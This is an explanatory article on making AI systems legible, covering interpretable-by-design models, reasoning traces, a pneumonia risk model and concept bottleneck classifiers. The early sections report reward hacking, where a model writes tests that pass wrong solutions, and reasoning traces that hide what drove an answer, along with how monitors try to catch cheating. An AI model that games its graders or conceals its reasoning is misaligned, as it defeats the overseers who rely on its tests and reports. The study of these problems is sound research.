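# When making an AI system legible changes what the system does

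## Three ways to make an AI system legible, and what each can change

Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker system can follow and check what an AI system does or writes. Most current AI systems have little of it unless someone works to make them legible. A developer can build a system so that its workings are readable, train it to write out reasoning that others can follow, or leave it unchanged and explain its decisions afterwards. Adding an explanation tool to a bank's loan model doesn't change the model, but replacing it with a simpler one that the bank can read may change who is refused a loan.

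### Models, rewards and reasoning traces

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a patient's records into a risk score or a question into an answer. Engineers train most modern models instead of writing their rules by hand. A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training algorithm adjusts them slightly whenever the output is wrong, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result often works very well, but nobody designed its inner steps. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

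A large language model is first trained on huge amounts of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a grader gives it a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks a sum or runs code.

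Many recent language models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle: something is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then distorted the clues to fit. A model with a trace tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Writing the trace helped produce the answer. Nearly all leading language models use a network design called the transformer, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of steps in a transformer has to pass through the written text at some point. The trace therefore serves as working memory, and training that changes the trace can change the answer too.

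Reinforcement learning also leads to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Much of the interest in reading traces comes from this problem. In a coding exercise in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the grader let the model define its own test function and accepted the solution if that function ran without an error, so even an empty function passed. After the model found this loophole in training, the share of responses that paired a wrong solution with a passing test the model had written reached 49.8%. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that developers' own documentation shows similar behavior in recent frontier models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement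 learning, at 13.9%. One pair of models is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from the mechanism.

### Where each route acts

Building a model to be interpretable by design restricts its structure so that a person can read the computation that produces the answer. A points table for loan applicants is a simple example. A more elaborate one is the concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts that people can understand and that the decision must pass through. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) writes this scheme as x → c → y. The model first turns the input x into scores for concepts c, such as "steady income" or "heavy debts", and then computes the answer y from those scores alone. If the second step is a weighted sum, anyone can redo it by hand.

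*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether a system actually uses a readable part to compute its output. The part must lie on the critical computation path, so that changing it directly changes the output. Some designs pass only partly because they let extra information bypass the named concepts through a side channel, which recovers accuracy but leaves a portion of every decision unreadable. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as readable by design, which seems fair as long as someone measures how much of the decision goes through the side channel.

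Training for legibility can change the reward without changing the system's structure. An output reward depends only on the final answer or action, while a trace reward depends on the text of the reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues note that with output reward alone, the only direct pressure on the trace is to help reach a correct answer. A trace reward adds other pressures, such as pressure towards shorter text, a certain style or valid steps. In practice, the effects of the two rewards are not fully separate, because the same weights often produce both the trace and the answer, so rewarding one can also change the other. This is one reason Korbak and colleagues call the readability of current traces fragile.

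A developer may also reward final solutions that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They got solutions that people could judge more easily, but their accuracy was lower than training for correctness alone had reached. They call this gap a legibility tax, meaning the accuracy or capability that a system loses by being made legible, compared with one trained for performance alone.

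A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after training. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, alter the input, measure how the output changes, and score each part of the input by its effect. For a refused loan, such a method might rerun the model with a different income figure and report how much the applicant's score rose. Explaining a decision this way doesn't change the model's weights or answers, so any later change happens because a person read the explanation and acted on it.

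The weakness of this route is that nobody trained the model to make the explanation true. Madsen and colleagues, who build readable-by-design models and so have a stake in the contrast, list several ways it can fail. An altered input may be so unlike the training data that the model's response reveals little about ordinary cases. A probe, a small classifier trained to find some piece of information in a model's internal numbers, can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Gao and colleagues take a more favorable view of methods that alter internal parts and measure the effect on the output. These methods give firmer evidence about single components, but the findings are too small to combine easily into an account of the whole model.

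### Four things that can change

Making a system more legible may change its answers on particular inputs, its overall accuracy, how it reaches an answer internally, or only its report of how it did so. The first two are different, as a small example shows, though people often treat them as the same.

Two loan models can each judge 90 of the same 100 applicants correctly and still disagree on as many as 20 of them. On a yes-or-no decision, the models disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If they make the same 10 mistakes, they never disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they both misjudge about one applicant, which leaves about 18 disagreements. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on 20 applicants, so a bank that replaced one model with the other would reverse 20 decisions and could truthfully report that accuracy had not changed.

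Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a general result: if the best model has error rate R, and a rival's error rate is at most ε higher, the two disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases. With R at 10% and ε at zero, the limit is 20%, which gives the 20 applicants. They also looked for such conflicts in real data. In records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, a rival model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people.

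The figure of 20 in 100 is a ceiling, because it comes from a deliberate search for the rival model that disagreed most. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons and found that similarly accurate models agreed far more often than the minimum that theory guarantees. Their models shared a simple form and obeyed the same constraints, which may account for some of the agreement. The only way to learn the actual number for a given pair of models is to count the cases on which they disagree.

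The way a system reaches its answers can change while every answer stays the same. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on every data point. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Neither an accuracy test nor a comparison of decisions would distinguish the two, but a regulator would care a great deal which one a bank was using.

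One way to make a model more legible is to improve only its report of how it works. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. If further training taught it to describe the two paths correctly and altered nothing else, it would still compute the sum the same way and answer 95.

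Telling these changes apart requires comparing two systems trained on the same data with the same computing power, one with the legibility requirement and one without. Madsen and colleagues trained families of language models with and without a module of named concepts, matching computing power at a range of levels, so that they could attribute the difference in performance to the module. They also compared their finished model with outside models trained on roughly 2 to 16 times more computing power. That comparison is useful to a buyer, but it cannot isolate the effect of legibility on performance because too much else differs between the models.

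Even a matched pair can mislead about individual answers, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce models that disagree on some inputs. A developer therefore needs several runs of each kind to see whether the legibility requirement adds disagreement beyond that background level. Comparing outputs is not enough to assess the inner route, so someone also has to alter parts of the model and see what changes.

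### Readable and still unfaithful

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or reasoning trace matches what actually produced the answer. Text can have either faithfulness or legibility without the other. To measure faithfulness, Madsen and colleagues use the explanation to predict how much the model's output score will change after an intervention, such as removing a word from the input. They then make the intervention and measure the actual change. The explanation passes if the predicted and actual changes differ by no more than a set tolerance, provided that training prepared the model for that kind of intervention.

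Reasoning traces rarely contain numbers that can be used to make predictions, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, judge faithfulness by four criteria instead. The written steps must matter to the answer (causal relevance), and the answer must depend on them (causal dependence). The trace must disclose every critical factor (completeness), and its steps should follow proper standards of reasoning (soundness). Soundness fits poorly with the other three, because a model that computes badly and reports its computation accurately is still faithful in the ordinary sense. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness is not a strict requirement.

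The main example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. In a typical trace, the model finds the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If the question includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy the 32 into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint. Every line of that trace is easy to read, and a reader would spot the wrong sum, but would take it for an arithmetic mistake and never learn that it came from the question.

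A trace can also be faulty when the answer is correct. A model might work out the third side as 16 cm, then use 13 cm a few lines later without comment and get the right perimeter. Following the written steps literally would give a different result, so the model must have done some of the computation without writing it down.

Anthropic reports a starker case. Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but Anthropic found no sign of the calculation with its tools. Those tools capture only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding the two paths in the addition example.

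### Monitorability and how to score it

Overseers often need to know only whether a model is cheating, which takes less than a full account of how it reached its answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can use a system's trace, actions or outputs to tell whether the system is misbehaving. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, stress that this depends on both the system and the monitor, since a perfectly faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that cannot read French. They also argue that monitorability does not require faithfulness. A trace can leave out most of the computation and still contain the sentence about tricking the tests. To keep traces useful in this way, a developer may have to give up some capability or training signal, or spend more on computing. This sacrifice is called the monitorability tax.

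Guan and colleagues compare models using g-mean², which is the true positive rate (the share of bad cases the monitor flags) times the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it clears). A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging runs by coin toss would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

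Accuracy would be a poor substitute for g-mean² because models misbehave at different rates. If 1 run in 100 involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its g-mean² is zero. F1, a common score that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad runs caught, also varies with how common bad runs are. For a monitor that is right 99% of the time on both good and bad runs, F1 is 0.99 when half the runs are bad and about 0.66 when 1 in 100 is, while g-mean² stays at 0.98.

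The score is less reliable when nobody knows the true label. Many tests add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. Guan and colleagues give an example with four answer options. Without the hint, the model picks the hinted option 25% of the time by chance. With it, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option in 85% of runs. The hint caused 80 of every 85 such answers, or 94%. An observer who sees only the rise from 25% to 85% can be sure that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85, or 71%.

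Guan and colleagues use that lower figure as the threshold, so a monitor that flags 71% of these answers gets a perfect sensitivity score even if it misses many that the hint influenced. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore concludes that, on tests of this kind, a higher g-mean² after training does not by itself establish that the monitor catches more of the answers that the hint caused. The ambiguity shrinks as lucky guesses become rarer, which is why Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

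## A hospital risk model that doctors could read and correct

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed to be admitted to hospital. Each model estimated a patient's probability of dying. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for people with weak immune systems.

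The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of weights that nobody can read directly. Another system in the project was less accurate but produced if-then rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the computer scientist Rich Caruana (2017) recalls that this system learned a surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying.

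The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought pneumonia patients with asthma probably did die less often than other pneumonia patients, as the records showed. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment more than offset their added risk. A model that rated them as low risk could have led doctors to send them home.

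Caruana's team could not see whether the neural network had learned the same pattern, but it very likely had. It was trained on the same records, and logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, had learned the pattern too. The team knew several ways to repair the network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They decided against the network because it might have similar errors that the rules had not revealed. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care, and the network might then rate them as low risk. The team chose logistic regression because they could correct its asthma error by changing one weight.

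They gave up some accuracy by doing so. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on another the gap was only about 0.02.

### A sum of curves

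Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the dataset with the smaller gap. It describes 14,199 patients by 46 inputs each, and about 11% of the patients died. They used a generalized additive model, or GAM, which gives every input its own curve and adds up the values. Their version, the GA²M, also has a few terms that each depend on two inputs:

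log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a constant that sets the baseline risk. Each fⱼ is the curve for one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ is a function of two inputs that a doctor can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms.

The training algorithm builds the curves from many small decision trees, so they can bend wherever the data support it. For the pneumonia model, it then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well they accounted for the remaining errors and kept the best 10, bringing the total to 56 terms. One of those pairs combines age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer, it is highest for the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer could not represent that reversal.

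To read the model, a doctor looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the scores. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a β₀ of about −2.2, so an 86-year-old with such a fever, whose other scores are all zero, has a total of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^0.85) converts this to a 30% risk of death.

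Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of readable and opaque models on this task and on a second one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

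Random forests and boosted trees combine too many decision trees for a person to follow. The comparison leaves out the old neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, level with the GA²M. The pneumonia test set contains only about 470 deaths, so differences of a few thousandths may be chance. Still, there is no sign that legibility reduced accuracy on either task.

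Much of the GA²M's gain over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of its curves. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into bands for the simpler models. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on those bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The readmission model is readable in a weaker sense. It has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, and nobody is going to review them all. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much each one raised a given patient's risk and examined the top six. That helps a doctor looking at one patient, but an error like the asthma rule could easily go unnoticed among thousands of terms.

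### Correcting the asthma curve

The GA²M learned that asthma lowers risk, just as the older models had. Its readability didn't prevent the mistake, but now anyone looking at the graph for asthma could see it. A doctor can set that graph to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. The other curves stay as they are. Since training centers each curve on an average score of zero, removing one doesn't systematically push predictions up or down.

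The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive care was again the reason. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the dataset contained no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had coded those rates as normal and entered them as zero. Predicted risk also fell after age 100, where there were very few patients. Caruana (2022) fixed this by requiring that the age curve never go down.

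Correcting the asthma curve may well make the model look worse on old records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients in the records died, compared with 11% of other patients, and that 20% of the asthma patients would have died without intensive care. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk fits the records well, but if doctors used it to send 1,000 of them home, about 200 would die instead of 50. An edited model that gives them a 20% risk would lead doctors to admit them, but it would be less accurate on the test set because it ranks them as higher risk than other patients, who died more often in the records.

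The edited and unedited models suit different purposes. The records show how likely patients were to die given the care they received, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how likely that patient is to die without it. Caruana points out that the unedited model would be right for an insurer, who wants to predict what will happen to patients under normal care.

Deleting the asthma column before training wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because a retrained model could pick up part of the same pattern through other inputs that are likely to be correlated with asthma, such as wheezing. Caruana therefore recommends keeping variables like asthma in the data and editing the finished model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests another repair.

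That 2018 article proposes adding an input for the missing information about care and retraining the model, which would then probably learn that asthma by itself raises risk. This works only if the records include enough asthma patients who did not get intensive care.

Deciding how high to redraw the curve is harder. The number isn't in the records, and withholding care from asthma patients to find it would be unethical, so a doctor has to estimate it. The doctor may also mistakenly remove a true pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, and that adding or removing inputs would change their shapes. Their study is good evidence that people can find and correct errors in a model like this, but they did not test an edited model on patients, so it doesn't show how much patients would benefit.

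### Why an accurate readable model often exists

Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes a much broader claim in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calling it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her argument is strongest for tabular data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She argues that on such data, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models once someone has prepared the data properly.

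One of Rudin's examples is a three-rule model for predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it is weaker evidence than her finding that standard machine learning methods also had little or no advantage over readable models in predicting reoffending. She reports a similar result on credit data.

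She also argues that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset misses the main benefit of readability. When she was predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

To explain why accurate readable models should be common, Rudin uses the idea of a Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains every model f for which

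error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

where f* is the best model found and ε is the loss of accuracy one will accept. A limited number of records cannot single out one best model, so many different models may fit almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is that some member is close to a simple function that people can read.

This is an argument about likelihood, and Rudin presents it as a theory that still needs support. A large set might contain no readable model, and Rudin acknowledges that finding one often requires difficult computation and people who know the field well. Models in the set can also make different predictions for the same person, as in the example of the 100 loan applicants.

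Rudin therefore proposes a policy that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### The gap in recent benchmarks

The best current test of Rudin's claim is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 real-world tables selected from 1,053 candidates. It includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern implementation of the GA²M, with settings that the EBM's developers helped choose. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means about ten expected wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000.

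*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a ranking of 99 methods from the end of October 2026. With default settings, the EBM scores 1,192, about the same as two popular boosted-tree programs, XGBoost at 1,209 and LightGBM at 1,184. But with tuned settings and several versions of each model combined, the EBM rises to 1,254 and LightGBM to 1,411, which implies that LightGBM would beat the EBM in about 71% of comparisons.

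Tabular foundation models are much further ahead. Developers train these large neural networks on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. The network can then use the labeled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels without further training. The highest-rated one in the ranking, Kumo-Tabular, scores 1,957 and would beat the tuned EBM about 98% of the time. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1,866 for another such model.

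Elo shows how often one method beats another but not by how much. The ranking also estimates how much switching to the best method on each table would reduce a given method's error. The average reduction is 20.6% for the tuned EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. By this measure, the EBM is close to boosted trees, and both are well behind the best foundation models.

This weakens Rudin's claim, which she made before tabular foundation models existed. She judged readable models by how close they came to the best boosted trees. When the best model is more accurate, a readable model that was once in the Rashomon set may no longer be close enough to belong to it.

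The gap varies greatly between datasets. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared EBMs with XGBoost on six datasets. On census income and diabetes data, they were nearly tied. On bicycle rentals, the EBM's typical error was 99.8 without pairs of inputs and 49.4 with them, against 40.6 for XGBoost. Inputs probably interact strongly in the rental data. For example, the hour of day may matter differently on workdays and weekends. Pairs capture most of that interaction, but a GA²M can't represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once.

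Koike also questions how readable EBMs are, since their curves and heat maps can be too jagged for anyone to check against what they know. His alternative allows only 15 smooth bumps or dips, each covering at most two inputs. Its error on the bicycle data was 66.0, so making the model easier to inspect made it considerably less accurate, even compared with another readable model.

The EBM's rating may understate what readable models can do, because another readable method may suit a given table better. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes, so someone who wants the most accurate readable classifier has to try several. Researchers are also using foundation models to produce readable models.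 *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which saves training time by generating all the curves of a GAM in a single pass. However, a GAM without pair terms still can't represent interactions.

TabArena gives every method the same fixed table, so it leaves out the step Rudin considers most important, which is improving the data after reading a model. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that this step could change the ranking. The benchmark also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. *Beyond IID* (2026) drops that assumption in some of its tests, for example by requiring predictions for a hospital absent from the training data. In its June 2026 results, tuned trees and conventional neural networks beat foundation models on such grouped data and on very large tables. It tested no GAMs, so we don't know how an EBM would compare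 on those data.

The accuracy gap is a reason for a hospital choosing a model today to test a foundation model alongside a readable one, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require. But the test score alone isn't enough to choose between them. TabArena tests models on randomly chosen rows from the same records, and in a test of that kind on the pneumonia data, a model would score better for having learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

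## Image classifiers that must decide through named concepts

Doctors can read the pneumonia model's curves because each input, such as age or temperature, means something to them. A curve for each pixel of an X-ray would be useless because a single pixel means nothing on its own. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea for image data, the concept bottleneck, which makes a model decide through concepts that people choose in advance, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". Developers have since built concept bottlenecks into language models too, including Steerling-8B.

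The model has two parts. A concept predictor g turns the image x into concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f computes the answer from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Training requires the right answer y and the right value of every concept c for each image, but the trained model takes only the image as input.

### Two losses and three ways to train

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and training tries to lower it. A concept bottleneck model has a concept loss, L_C, which compares the predicted concepts with the true ones, and a task loss, L_Y, which does the same for the final answer. Koh and colleagues used them in three ways:

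- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, while f learns separately from the true concept values. It receives g's imperfect scores only after training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from the scores g produces, so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimizing L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

If λ is zero, nothing ties the scores to their names.

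Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. They compared the results with a standard network that ignored the concepts:

| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Birds misidentified |
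|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Having to decide through named concepts did not make predictions worse on the knee X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by over 6 with the other two methods. The most accurate bird classifier, with an error rate of 16.2%, was a network that predicted the concepts as a side task. It does not compute its answer from the concept scores, so changing one has no effect on the answer.

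The bottleneck also made the model rely less on image backgrounds. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background less useful for predicting concepts than for predicting species.

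### Correcting one concept

The main attraction of these models is that a person can correct them while using them. Suppose a classifier separates Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows with this formula, whose weights are invented:

score = −1.5 + 3 × (striped chest) − 2 × (warm-colored chest)

The classifier labels a bird Savannah when the score is positive. In a dim photograph of a Savannah sparrow, the concept predictor fails to detect the stripes and gives both concepts a value of 0. The score is −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% probability of Savannah, so the classifier labels the bird Le Conte's. A person sees the stripes and changes "striped chest" to 1. The score becomes −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, which raises the probability to 82% and changes the label to Savannah.

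The person doesn't have to know what a Savannah sparrow looks like. The correction also applies only to this photograph, whereas redrawing the asthma curve changed every asthma patient's score.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded values. On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the joint and sequential bird models, a concept score has no fixed maximum, so Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected related bird attributes together, so one answer about wing color set every wing-color score. Accuracy on the birds improved substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because they chose the attributes at random. They call the bird results optimistic because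 the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

Independent models gained the most from correction, because their label predictors had learned from true concept values. Correcting a joint knee model with a λ of only 0.01 slightly increased its error, apparently because its scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that the concept's true value doesn't contain. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) gives the example of a classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values can't distinguish them. But a jointly trained model could score cats slightly higher on fur and dogs slightly higher on tail, and its label predictor could then identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

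An example with invented numbers shows why training encourages this. Suppose the model gives cats 0.97 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and dogs the reverse. Compared with giving 0.97 to both, these scores add only about 0.02 to the usual concept loss, but the task loss can fall from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to almost zero. Anyone reading the scores would see two correctly detected concepts without knowing that the small difference between them decided the answer. If that person looked at a dog and correctly set "fur" to 1, fur would exceed tail and the answer would change to cat.

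Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage in the knee data. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The predictor's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models, which had to estimate the concept from the X-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Their single score must have contained much more information than the concept it was named after. Independent and sequential models had errors close to the predictor's.

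Sequential training doesn't always prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts for telling odd digits from even ones. Neither concept was true of any remaining digit, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, because the concept scores also reflected how far each digit was from looking like a 4 or a 5.

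The simplest remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to the label predictor, which removes the small differences in score that carry the leaked information. This usually lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues try to recover the lost accuracy by predicting the concepts in sequence, so that the model can learn, for instance, that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. Even yes-or-no values can leak information when there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless ones captured a surprising amount about the digits. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, by Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, proposes keeping graded scores but removing the leaked information with Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network.

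Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether adding an unnamed score would keep extra information out of the named ones. In their artificial task, the answer is yes if at least two of three independent facts are true, but the model has names for only two of the facts. Those two facts alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two named scores must have carried information about the third fact. Adding an unnamed score didn't fix this, because that score didn't consistently capture the third fact and sometimes carried information about the named ones.

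### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Real concept lists are usually incomplete. A developer can then accept lower accuracy or add a side channel that carries unnamed information from the image to the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, compared these options on the bird photographs using only 22 attributes. An independently trained model without a side channel was 47.6% accurate, and a model with 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 named ones was 73.3% accurate.

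A side channel can make correction useless, because the label predictor may learn to ignore the named concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error in the answer after every concept is set to its true value. With this loss, the side-channel model improved as he corrected its concepts, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 corrected. He calls leakage "benign" when it fills gaps in the concept list without interfering with corrections. He also argues that a strict model with an incomplete list is much less accurate than a side-channel model and no better at explaining its answers.

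Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give a reason to doubt the last part of that argument: a model can respond well to corrections and still take much of its answer from the side channel. Their test switches off the side channel and counts how often the answer stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy did poorly on this test, even when the named concepts were sufficient for the task. Penalizing changes in the answer made the models rely more on their concepts and respond better to correction. In one comparison on photographs of celebrities, this lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

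But the penalty can't supply information that the list lacks. On the 22-attribute bird task, the side-channel model's lead of about 26 points probably depends largely on information that no reader can see. This leakage may be harmless to someone correcting the model, but it leaves a serious gap in any explanation of the model's answer.

Correcting only some of the concepts can make a model worse, and people rarely check them all. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained side-channel models on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the models were better on average once every concept was correct, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss rose above its starting level at some point. This is probably because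 correcting one score and leaving the rest alone gives the label predictor a combination that did not occur in training.

Verghese and colleagues added a loss that penalizes any single correction that makes the answer worse. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Most of the remaining harm was tiny, as the average worst increase in loss fell by 92.6%. Less complete lists were associated with more harm, so a more complete list still helps.

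### Measuring leakage and generating concepts automatically

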